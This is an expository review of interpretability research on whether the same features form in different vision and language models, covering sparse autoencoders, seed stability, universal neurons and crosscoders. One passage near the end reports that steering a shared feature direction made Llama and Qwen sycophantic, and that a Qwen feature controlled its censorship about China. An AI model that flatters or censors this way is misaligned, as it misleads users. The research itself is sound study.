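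*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the method to the sixth through tenth layers. The SAEs found features for colours, animal body parts, kinds of dog, and animals facing left or right. In one sequence, features for left-facing and right-facing animals lead to a feature for animal faces in the next layer, much like the pathways for dog heads that Olah and colleagues traced through neurons. Both Gorton and Bozoukov presented selected examples, so their work doesn't show what proportion of a vision model's features can't be found by examining individual neurons.

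SAEs also don't always preserve everything that a network's own units carry. Olson and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of three image models, with and without an SAE in between. The SAE raised accuracy on ImageNet from 83.2% to 83.8% for DINOv2, and from 79.7% to 81.9% for CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. For ResNet, a convolutional network, it lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 78.3%. Accuracy for ResNet also fell on all four sets of unusual images, such as sketches. Olson and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell because ResNet was trained only on ImageNet, which made its features less general. It may therefore be worth comparing neurons as well as learned directions in the older convolutional networks.

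### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, a feature divides into several as the dictionary grows. For Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 features has one base64 feature, a dictionary of 4,096 has three, and a dictionary of 16,384 has many more.

The three base64 features in the middle dictionary correspond to real differences in the text. One responds mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. This distinction helps predict the next token, because two digits in a row usually form a single token. A token with only one digit is therefore unlikely to be followed by another digit, and the digit feature gives digits much less support as the next token. The third feature responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text, which the researchers recognized only after decoding the strings that activated it most.

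Splitting makes it harder to compare models. If a rare, broad feature splits into *k* equally common parts that never overlap, each part has a correlation of about 1/√*k* with the whole, or 0.58 for three parts and 0.45 for five. Two SAEs of different sizes may then fail to match on something that both represent, so two models with identical features could appear to differ if researchers trained a larger SAE on one of them.

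The base64 features meet the definition of a family in *Zoom In*, but no single operation relates them the way rotation relates the curve detectors. One difference between them is the type of character, and another is what the string encodes. Splitting doesn't produce a neat hierarchy either, because features also merge as dictionaries grow.

Token-in-context features are closer to a vision family. In a larger dictionary, the feature for "the" in mathematics has a more specific version for machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier". Such features vary along one recognizable dimension, the subject of the text, although subjects have no natural order as angles do.

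Splitting probably also happens without SAEs, even if the size of the dictionary determines how much of it researchers see. Elhage and colleagues saw a neuron for hexadecimal code in a small model apparently split into neurons for individual hexadecimal characters in a larger one. They also found three neurons for the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans text. They suggested that neurons for a given token in a given language might form a family with a kind of equivariance to language, but did not investigate this in detail.

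### Different seeds, different dictionaries

A more serious problem is that two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same model, can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

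By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each shared only 42% of them for a layer of Pythia 160M, and two with about 131,000 each shared 30% for a layer of Llama 3 8B. Adding more seeds raised the share only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many unmatched features had good explanations of what they responded to. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words.

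Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses. When features from two models fail to match, the SAEs may therefore be the cause. If two SAEs trained on the same language model agree on only 30% of their features, SAEs trained on a language model and a vision model are unlikely to agree on more. Researchers who compare models this way need to report how well each SAE agrees with a second one trained on the same model.

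How many features recur across training runs depends partly on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a fixed limit of 64 active at a time. Of these features, 52% recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% recurred in at most 5%. These figures can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions. When they used a penalty on active features instead of a fixed limit, 81% recurred in nearly every run and only 0.3% in almost none, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the SAEs with a fixed limit. Longer training did not eliminate the features that almost never recurred, whose share levelled off at about 8%.

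Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features matter less than their number suggests. Because unstable features fire less often, they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Explanations of unstable features also mentioned fragments of words much more often than explanations of stable ones. Stability was also a better test than readability, since the share of stable features collapsed in the GPT-2 with random weights even though some explanations scored highly.

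They attribute the instability to some features lying in a lower-dimensional space, which an SAE can divide up in many equally good ways. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs. In GPT-2, the unstable features likewise span a space that recurs from seed to seed. However, this space has an effective dimension of about 60% of the residual stream's, so knowing that it recurs doesn't much narrow down where the unstable features lie. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

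### Making dictionaries agree

One remedy came from work on vision. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to learn dictionaries on four vision models, and found that small changes in the data could change an ordinary SAE's dictionary considerably. Older methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less well. The paper proposes restricting each direction in the dictionary to a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This keeps the directions within the region the data occupy, whereas an ordinary SAE can place them anywhere.

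If every run starts from similar data points, the SAEs may agree more under this restriction because of those starting points rather than because they have found the model's own features. Li (2026) reports in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* that Brzozowski and Chung traced the stability of archetypal SAEs to how they are initialized and to the measure used to score them.

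Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applied a related idea to language models by starting the SAE's directions at noisy copies of real activation vectors, then letting them change freely during training. In the largest SAE, with 524,000 features, this reduced the number of active features by about 17% and the reconstruction error by about 4%. The researchers did not report whether this made SAEs trained with different random seeds more similar.

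Li used a stricter test of agreement on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP (a model trained on images and text). Li removed a feature from the activations, ran the rest of the encoder and recorded the change in its output, then did the same with the matching feature from an SAE trained with another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

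Even features with the same direction can fail such a test if they are active on different parts of an image. Let *c* be the cosine between the two directions, ρ the cosine between the two lists of activations, and *r* the size of the second list divided by that of the first. At the layer where the features are removed, the relative squared difference is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

If the directions are identical (*c* = 1) and the activations equally strong (*r* = 1), but ρ is only 0.8, the result is 0.4, which is above the limit of 0.25. This simple calculation correctly predicted the outcome at the encoder's output for nearly 99% or more of pairs.

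In the sixth layer of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% in the eleventh layer of SigLIP and 70% in the eleventh layer of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, so the matches are real. But matching directions alone would overcount them, since 208 of the 512 pairs with similar directions in both encoder and decoder failed in the sixth layer of DINOv2.

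These percentages can't show whether vision or language features are more stable, because Li tested the features' effects while Paulo and Belrose compared their directions. But both studies found less agreement between larger dictionaries. In Li's test of the eleventh layer of DINOv2, doubling the dictionary from 3,072 to 6,144 features reduced the share of pairs that passed from 70% to 41%.

Li's results also cast some doubt on the idea that unstable features are just different ways of dividing up the same space. If they were, combining features from the second SAE should often reproduce the effect of a poorly matched feature from the first. Li fitted such combinations using all the features of the second SAE, but in each setting, at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 poorly matched pairs then passed. The two findings may still be compatible, because features can span the same space without being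 active on the same inputs.

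## Do the same features form in different vision models?

Some of the same features form in different vision models. Researchers have found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in convolutional networks of quite different designs. Automatic searches have also matched features for colours, contours and object parts between models that differ in architecture, task and training data. But each model has many features with no known counterpart. Most of these searches also rely on correlation, which can pair features that are related but not the same.

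### The 2020 evidence

Olah and colleagues based their universality claim on two families of features, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. They found both in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image classifiers that range from eight layers to about fifty. Low-level features like these also formed in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, and repeatedly in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. Olah and colleagues had not yet compared models enough to know whether these features were typical.

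Other researchers had already found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but Olah and colleagues did not think this showed that the same features form in each, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector could correlate just as highly. Suppose that 20 of 100 photographs show dogs and another 5 show other furry things. If the fur detector fires equally on all 25 and the dog detector equally on the 20, their correlation is 0.87, far above the 0.5 that some researchers count as a match. The detectors differ only on the five photographs of fur without a dog, so the correlation depends heavily on which photographs the researchers use.

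For stronger proof, researchers would first have to establish what several features respond to, as they did for InceptionV1's curve detectors, and show that those same features form in many models. They would then have to find matching features in several layers of each model and show that similar weights connect them. A fur detector and a dog-body detector would probably fail this second test, since one would draw on textures and the other on heads and legs. The larger comparisons have used activations rather than weights, so they don't provide the second kind of proof.

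### Four copies of AlexNet

Li, Yosinski and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies reached 58.7% to 58.8% accuracy. The researchers recorded each neuron's activations on the ImageNet validation photographs, then correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the same layer of another.

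They paired the neurons in two ways. One method gave each neuron in the first network its most correlated partner in the second, even if several neurons chose the same partner. The other gave every neuron a different partner and maximized the total correlation. The two methods agreed for many neurons, especially those with close matches. In the first layer, the correlations ran from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Deeper layers matched less well:

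| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with no match above 0.5 | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also picks up relationships that aren't straight lines, gave similar results.

A neuron can lack a match even when both networks represent the same thing. For example, one network might use six neurons to represent human faces and the other five, leaving one unmatched. Li and colleagues therefore trained a linear map to predict each neuron in one network from as few neurons as possible in the other. In the first layer, about five neurons were enough for a reasonable prediction. In the second, two or three did nearly as well as an unrestricted map. The networks seem to share small groups of features in these layers but divide them among neurons differently. In the three deeper layers, even an unrestricted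 map predicted poorly, and the researchers did not know whether the networks differed or the map had failed to train properly.

### Rosetta Neurons

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) tested a harder case than copies of one architecture. In *Rosetta Neurons*, they looked for neurons that recur across eight models with different architectures and tasks. Of the five models that process existing images, one learned from class labels, one from captions, and three without labels. The remaining three models are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random noise into pictures.

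The researchers used a GAN to generate 1,600 pictures and ran them through one of the other models. They resized the two models' activation maps to a common grid and correlated every neuron in the GAN with every neuron in the other model, regardless of layer. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches. After repeating this for the other image-processing models, they kept the GAN neurons that had been paired with a neuron in every model, and grouped those that duplicated one another.

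About 50 concepts typically remained for each set of pictures. For pictures of the tench, a kind of fish, they included the fish, a person's head, hand and shirt, and things that are harder to name, such as contours, shading and skin tone. Fifty is few for models with thousands of neurons each, but a neuron counted only if it had a match in every other model.

The search doesn't always show what matched neurons have in common. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, a matched pair of neurons still fired where the tongue would normally be. Because both neurons fired there, the models probably share something, but it isn't simply a tongue detector. Misidentifying what the neurons share is more likely when the search uses a single class of pictures, because a tongue and its usual surroundings nearly always appear together.

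To go beyond correlation, the researchers adjusted a GAN's input until the activation of a chosen neuron fell. The corresponding object, such as the food on a plate or the beer in a glass, disappeared from the picture. This is good evidence about what the GAN's neuron represents, but weaker evidence about its partner neurons in other models, because the experiment did not change them.

### One dictionary for three models

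A search for matching neurons will miss features that two models share but divide differently among their neurons. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead trained one dictionary of 6,144 features for three vision transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP and a classifier trained on ImageNet, which they call ViT.

Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same list of features. At each training step, the program picks one model at random and encodes its last-layer activations for a batch of images, keeping only the strongest features. All three decoders then try to reconstruct their own model's activations from that one list. If the program picks model *i*, the loss is

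$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big\lVert \mathbf{A}^{(j)}-\mathbf{Z}\,\mathbf{D}^{(j)}\big\rVert_F,\qquad \mathbf{Z}=\Psi^{(i)}\big(\mathbf{A}^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{A}^{(j)}$ holds model *j*'s activations, $\mathbf{D}^{(j)}$ is its decoder, $\Psi^{(i)}$ is the chosen model's encoder and **Z** holds the shared features. The program then updates the chosen model's encoder and decoder. A feature that helps reconstruct all three models' activations lowers the loss more than one that helps with a single model's, so training favours shared features.

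To measure how evenly a feature is shared, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often it fired in each model. If $p_i$ is model *i*'s share of all the firings, the feature's firing entropy is

$$-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\log p_i$$

This measure is 1 for a feature that fires equally often in all three models, 0.63 for one that fires equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 for one that fires in only one model. The values clustered around 1 and 0.6. More than 1,000 features were at the top of the scale, and few were below 0.2.

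A feature can fire equally often in different models but on different things, so the researchers also counted how often a feature fired in all three models at the same place in an image. For roughly the hundred most important features, this happened in 50% to 80% of firings, but the average across features was 27% for DINOv2, 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP. Features that more often fired in all three models at once also tended to contribute more to the reconstructions, with a correlation of 0.63. Part of this correlation is automatic, because firing often raises a feature's average activation, which counts towards its importance, and also gives it more chances to fire in all three models at once.

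The shared features ranged from yellow, blue, curves and crosses to thin wiry objects, bolts, dog faces and open animal jaws. To compare what a feature meant in each model, the researchers generated the image that activated it most. The curves in DINOv2's images were larger than those in the other models' images. A feature for brown grass fires on photographs of grass in all three models, but its generated images showed only grass in some models and added birds in others. The feature therefore doesn't seem to represent quite the same thing in each model, which resembles the problem of the fur and dog detectors.

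Some features fired in only one model. DINOv2 had features for lines converging on a vanishing point, tilted scenes, and the corners and top faces of boxes. The researchers suggest that these come from its training, which rewards consistency between different views and crops of an image. SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text, had a feature for both star shapes and the written word "star", and another for musical instruments and printed notes.

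Thasarathan and colleagues also trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each model and looked for the shared features among those it learned. Only 38% of the shared features had a counterpart (a cosine similarity above 0.5) in ViT's autoencoder, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. They concluded that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But low overlap alone doesn't show this, because two autoencoders trained on the same model can also differ in most of their features.

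### Larger models

The 2023 search for Rosetta Neurons failed on diffusion models, which usually build a picture by removing noise over many steps. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) used newer diffusion models that need only one step. It compared them with three series of image-processing transformers, OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio, with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. Each comparison used 50,000 generated images spread across the ImageNet classes. Two neurons matched only if each was the other's closest match, which was a stricter rule than before.

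Larger models had more matched neurons, but the number grew more slowly than model size, roughly in proportion to $N^{\alpha}$, where *N* is the number of neurons and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched neurons, so the matched share falls to about 40% of what it was. The pattern also held for neurons that matched across three models. It disappeared in untrained networks and when the researchers shuffled one model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the other's. Shuffling left only about 20 to 100 matches.

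Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share by superposition. Their theory assumes that a model gives the most useful features nearly pure neurons and mixes the rest, in ways that differ from model to model. Let *s* be the variance that a neuron's main feature contributes, divided by the variance of everything else in the neuron. If two neurons have the same main feature but otherwise unrelated mixtures, their correlation is

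$$\rho=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s_1)(1+1/s_2)}}$$

The correlation is 0.8 when *s* is 4 in both neurons and 0.5 when it is 1 in both. The theory predicts that matched neurons should become purer as models grow. To test this, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the images that most activated OpenCLIP neurons and asked whether the images shared a single visual feature. In larger models, the answer was yes more often for matched neurons and less often for the others.

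If this explanation is right, the share of matched neurons could fall as models get larger even if the share of features they have in common doesn't, because larger models may only mix the less important features differently.

It is unclear whether sharing falls with depth. The neurons that Dravid and colleagues matched were spread over many layers, with no consistent pattern. In one OpenCLIP model they were concentrated in the early layers, but in others they were not. This doesn't necessarily contradict the decline that Li and colleagues saw in AlexNet. Li and colleagues compared neurons only within the same layer and required a correlation above 0.5, whereas Dravid and colleagues searched all layers and set no minimum correlation. The shared dictionary covers only the last layer of each model, so it can't be used to test whether sharing changes with depth.

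### High-low frequency detectors in the mouse brain

In 2020, Olah and colleagues suggested that high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other, might be found in the brain. *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2022) reported mouse neurons that tolerate changes in only part of their receptive field. The full study, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026), found that these neurons also tend to prefer finer detail in one part than in the other.

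The researchers showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's responses. For 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses to new photographs was 0.71, after allowing for noise. They then used the networks to design 20 images for each neuron that were as different from each other as possible but should all produce at least 85% of its strongest response. When they showed these images to the same mice, 500 neurons in eight mice responded on average at 75% of the level their single best image produced.

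For many neurons, the 20 images shared one part and varied in the other. The varying part always looked like a piece of the same texture, and it didn't matter which piece. To check this, Ding and colleagues built new images with a fixed pattern on one side and random pieces of texture on the other. These produced 86% of the response to the original 20, compared with 31% for images made entirely of texture.

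Like high-low frequency detectors, most of these neurons preferred different levels of detail in the two parts. Among 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, 77% preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part, and about 5% preferred the reverse. The researchers also replaced the bird and the background in bird photographs with different stripes. According to the predictive networks, 99% of the neurons responded most to a piece of the image that contained a boundary. The two sides of that boundary differed only in stripe width for 39% of the neurons, only in stripe angle for 22%, and in both for 38%. Simulated versions of the classic simple and complex cells mostly preferred uniform stripes. Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, explained in a University of Göttingen release that those cells detect edges defined by brightness, whereas the new ones respond to differences in texture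 or spatial frequency.

These results support the universality claim, but less strongly than a confirmed prediction would, because the experiment was a general search for the changes that neurons tolerate and did not test whether mice have high-low frequency detectors. It also used convolutional networks, which tend to form these detectors anyway and so could have produced the results themselves. The responses of the live neurons make this unlikely for the two-part structure, but the results for striped birds come only from the networks' predictions.

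The mouse neurons also differ from the artificial ones in needing a particular pattern on one side. Replacing that pattern with random pieces of photographs reduced the response to 55%. So although both kinds of neuron prefer differences in spatial frequency, they probably don't detect the same feature. It is also unclear whether the mouse neurons detect object boundaries specifically or, like the artificial detectors, any change of texture. The striped birds don't show which, because every boundary in them is also a change of texture.

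## Do the same features form in different language models?

Many learned features recur in different language models, but few neurons do. When researchers trained GPT-2 several times from different random seeds, only 1% to 5% of the neurons in one copy had close counterparts in the others. Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) match much better, even between models with different architectures. Nobody has measured language models and vision networks in the same way, so these figures don't show that features recur less often in language models.

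### Neurons in five copies of GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies each of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. For each size, they correlated each neuron in one reference copy with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons per copy, so this required comparing nearly 39 billion pairs. They then kept each reference neuron's best match in each of the other copies.

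The best of 98,304 candidates will correlate somewhat with almost anything. To find out how much, the researchers multiplied the activations in each layer of the other copies by a random matrix, which roughly rotates the activation space. Each axis of the rotated layer is an arbitrary mixture of neurons. If a neuron matches these mixtures as well as it matches real neurons, the other copy has no special counterpart for it. The excess correlation of neuron *i* is its average advantage over this baseline:

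$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron *j* in copy *m*, and $\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation with axis *j* of a rotated layer. A neuron is universal if its excess is above 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average best match of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 has an excess of 0.6, so it is universal. If its average best match were 0.6, the excess would be 0.4 and it would not qualify, although some other studies would count a correlation of 0.6 as a match.

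In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. A neuron's best and worst matches among the four copies differed by only 0.05 on average, so one unusual copy can't explain the low figures.

Universal neurons rarely fire but sometimes receive very strong input, as expected of neurons that respond to a single thing. The inputs to other neurons roughly follow a bell curve, which a mixture of many features would tend to produce. Gurnee and colleagues took the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of a network's behavior.

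They also wondered whether larger models have fewer universal neurons. Size alone doesn't explain their results, since Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 Small but has about the same share of universal neurons as GPT-2 Medium. The outputs of larger models may agree more across copies trained from different random seeds. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the copies' predictions first converge during training and then diverge. They slowly converge again in larger models but not in smaller ones. Two copies can make similar predictions even if their neurons mix features differently.

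### When universal neurons appear

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, the researchers examined five copies of GPT-2 Small at three points in training, using 5 million tokens:

| Excess correlation above | 25% of training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Most of the universal neurons were therefore present a quarter of the way through training, although the study can't show how much earlier they formed. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. The table also shows that lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share of neurons counted as universal by almost five.

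The researchers then set the outputs of the universal neurons to zero. This changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing non-universal neurons did, especially in the first layer. They concluded that universal neurons are a core part of what the model has learned.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the size of the second group is unclear. The paper describes it both as a control and as all the non-universal neurons, but it was probably much smaller than that, since it would be very surprising if a model barely changed after losing about 94% of its neurons. Second, Gurnee and colleagues also found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, and removing any neuron with large weights is likely to do more damage. A fairer control would use non-universal neurons with equally large weights.

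### From neurons to learned features

If the copies learn the same features but spread them over their neurons differently, learned features should match better than neurons. The one-layer transformer with the Arabic and base64 features allows a direct test because its developers trained a second copy from another seed. They trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on each copy, then matched every feature in the first with the closest one in the second. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. Some of this gap may arise because each feature had 4,096 possible matches, while each neuron had only 512.

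Features that fire on the same tokens can still have different output weights, which measure how much a feature raises or lowers the likelihood of each possible next token. The two Arabic features had an activation correlation of 0.91, but their output weights had a correlation of only 0.23. In the most extreme case, two other features both fired on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations such as "@pone.0082392". Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their output weights were negatively correlated.

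The researchers' explanation is that most output weights don't matter. Both "pone" features strongly promote the full stop that comes next, and their weights for all other tokens are close to random noise. Suppose each feature gives the full stop a weight of 10 and gives 50,000 other tokens unrelated random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. If we multiply the two features' weights for each token and add up the products, the full stop contributes 10 × 10 = 100 and the other tokens contribute almost nothing. But each feature's sum of squares is about 600, with 100 from the full stop and 50,000 × 0.01 = 500 from the other tokens, so the correlation is only about 100/600, or 0.17. The noise has almost no effect on predictions, because it applies to tokens that were already very unlikely.

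To measure the effects that matter, the researchers multiplied a feature's activation on each token by its output weight for the token that came next. If a "pone" feature has an activation of 3 and an output weight of 10 for a full stop, and a full stop comes next, the score is 3 × 10 = 30. Features with highly correlated activations usually had highly correlated scores too, so the researchers considered activation correlation a good measure of similarity in both activations and effects. This argument works for a one-layer model, but in a deep one, researchers would have to check the effects by changing or removing the features.

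### Mamba and transformers

Shared features should be easiest to find in two copies of one model. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder case by comparing Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, a language model without attention. Mamba instead keeps a running summary of the text, called its state, and updates it at every token. The two models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same collection of text.

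The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. Using 1 million tokens, they then found the most correlated Mamba feature, in any layer, for every Pythia feature. For comparison, they also matched Pythia's features with those from a second training run of Pythia, and with those from a second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia. They repeated the comparison with larger models. The average best correlations were:

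| Pythia's features compared with | Small models | 2.8-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Other SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 | 0.878 |
| Another training run of Pythia | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |

In the small models, changing both the architecture and the training run lowered the average best match by only 0.044 more than changing the training run alone. Retraining the SAEs alone lowered it from 1 to 0.806, so SAE training accounts for more of the mismatch than the architecture does. Random SAEs averaged a little under 0.2. Individual neurons in Pythia had an average best match of only 0.291 among Mamba's nearest equivalents to neurons.

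Matches were weaker for RWKV, which combines ideas from transformers and older recurrent networks. The average best match was 0.61 for Pythia's features in RWKV and 0.49 for RWKV's features in Pythia.

The closest matches are mostly simple features that respond to one token, such as a punctuation mark. Pairs of more abstract features often have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8 even when both seem to concern the same subject, because they fire more strongly on different examples. A weak match may therefore mean that the other model lacks the feature, or only that the feature is complex, so Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture.

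They also compared the circuit for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", the model predicts "Potter". In a transformer, one attention head records at "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, a second head uses that record to find "Potter" and copy it.

To find the equivalent in Mamba, the researchers ran the model on the original text and on a version with a different second word. They then replaced activations from the first run with those from the second, one path at a time, and measured how much the correct prediction weakened. The state in layer 17 mattered most. A small convolution, which combines each token with the few before it, joins "Harry" and "Potter" and writes them into this state. When "Harry" appears again, the model retrieves "Potter" from the state.

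Mamba thus follows much the same steps as a transformer, except that it stores the pair one token late, at the word after "Potter". Wang and colleagues don't know why. They based the comparison on their interpretation of the two circuits, not on a numerical measure of similarity.

### One dictionary for several newer models

Work from 2026 extends these comparisons to models from different developers, which usually have different tokenizers. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 series. To handle the different tokenizers, they matched stretches of tokens that spell out the same text. As in the shared dictionary for three vision transformers, each model's feature values have to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own.

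The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. Most of its features applied about equally to all four models, even when active features were selected separately for each model. Correlations between models were 1.8 times as high as with separately trained SAEs whose features were paired afterwards.

As Ognev and colleagues partly acknowledge, much of that last improvement could come from the training method, which pushes the feature values towards agreement. But the method can't add information that a model lacks. One model's feature values recovered about 75% of the variance in another's activations, although the method used all four models to select the active features. The models therefore share a great deal of information, whether or not each would yield the same features if studied separately.

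A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs two models' activations from one shared dictionary of features. It favours features that both models use, so it can also hide differences between them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore reserves part of the dictionary for each model.

In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the part of the dictionary reserved for Qwen included a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and the part reserved for Llama included one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature changed how much the model censored its answers about China. The number of such features is a poor measure of how different the models are, because the researchers decided how much of the dictionary to reserve. In tests on artificial data, their method also found more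 of the truly exclusive features, but it usually produced more false alarms too.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested whether features shared by Llama and Qwen have the same effects in both models. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared features closest to it and combined the corresponding directions in Qwen. Adding this combined direction to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. This is stronger evidence of a shared feature space than correlation alone, because it shows that the directions have similar effects.

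*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. A crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and learned fewer features specific to the mixture-of-experts model than to the ordinary one. Nobody has yet checked what these features respond to.

### Are the features arranged alike?

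*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) examined whether features that match across models also have similar relations to one another within each model. The researchers first paired each feature in one model with its most correlated feature in another. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained.

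They then compared the directions of the remaining features using two measures that ignore rotation. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main axes, finds the combinations of axes that correlate best between the models, and averages those correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every pair of features in each model and checks whether the pairs fall in the same order in both. For example, the models would score as more similar if both placed "March" closer to "April" than to "anger".

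For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. The RSA score was lower, at 0.195, but still far above the 0.0004 for random pairs. The two models' features thus share some large-scale structure, but the distances between individual features agree much less.

Some groups of related features also scored well. In Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 pairs of emotion features scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Country features in two Gemma models scored 0.39, which was not significantly better than shuffled pairs.

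These scores describe only the features that survived the filters. The method requires a common tokenizer, so the models in each pair also came from the same series or a closely related one. Individual features can match well without being arranged similarly. Some sets of pairs had an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of about 0.03.

### Untrained models can look more alike than trained ones

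Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, showed that similar arrangements may not come from learning at all. They gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and compared the models' activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA). If *X* and *Y* hold two models' activations, with one row per problem and the average row subtracted, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

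This is the same as making a table for each model that shows how similar its activations are for each pair of problems, then measuring how well the tables agree. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating either model's activation space doesn't change it.

Trained models had an average similarity score of 0.612, compared with 0.864 for versions with random weights. A second measure, the share of each problem's five nearest neighbours that two models have in common, was also higher for untrained models (0.592 against 0.435). Usama and Chang concluded that much of the similarity comes from the transformer architecture, and that training makes models less similar. However, trained models scored 0.875 in layers before the point where a simple classifier could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in later layers. Training may therefore reduce similarity mainly in the later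 layers.

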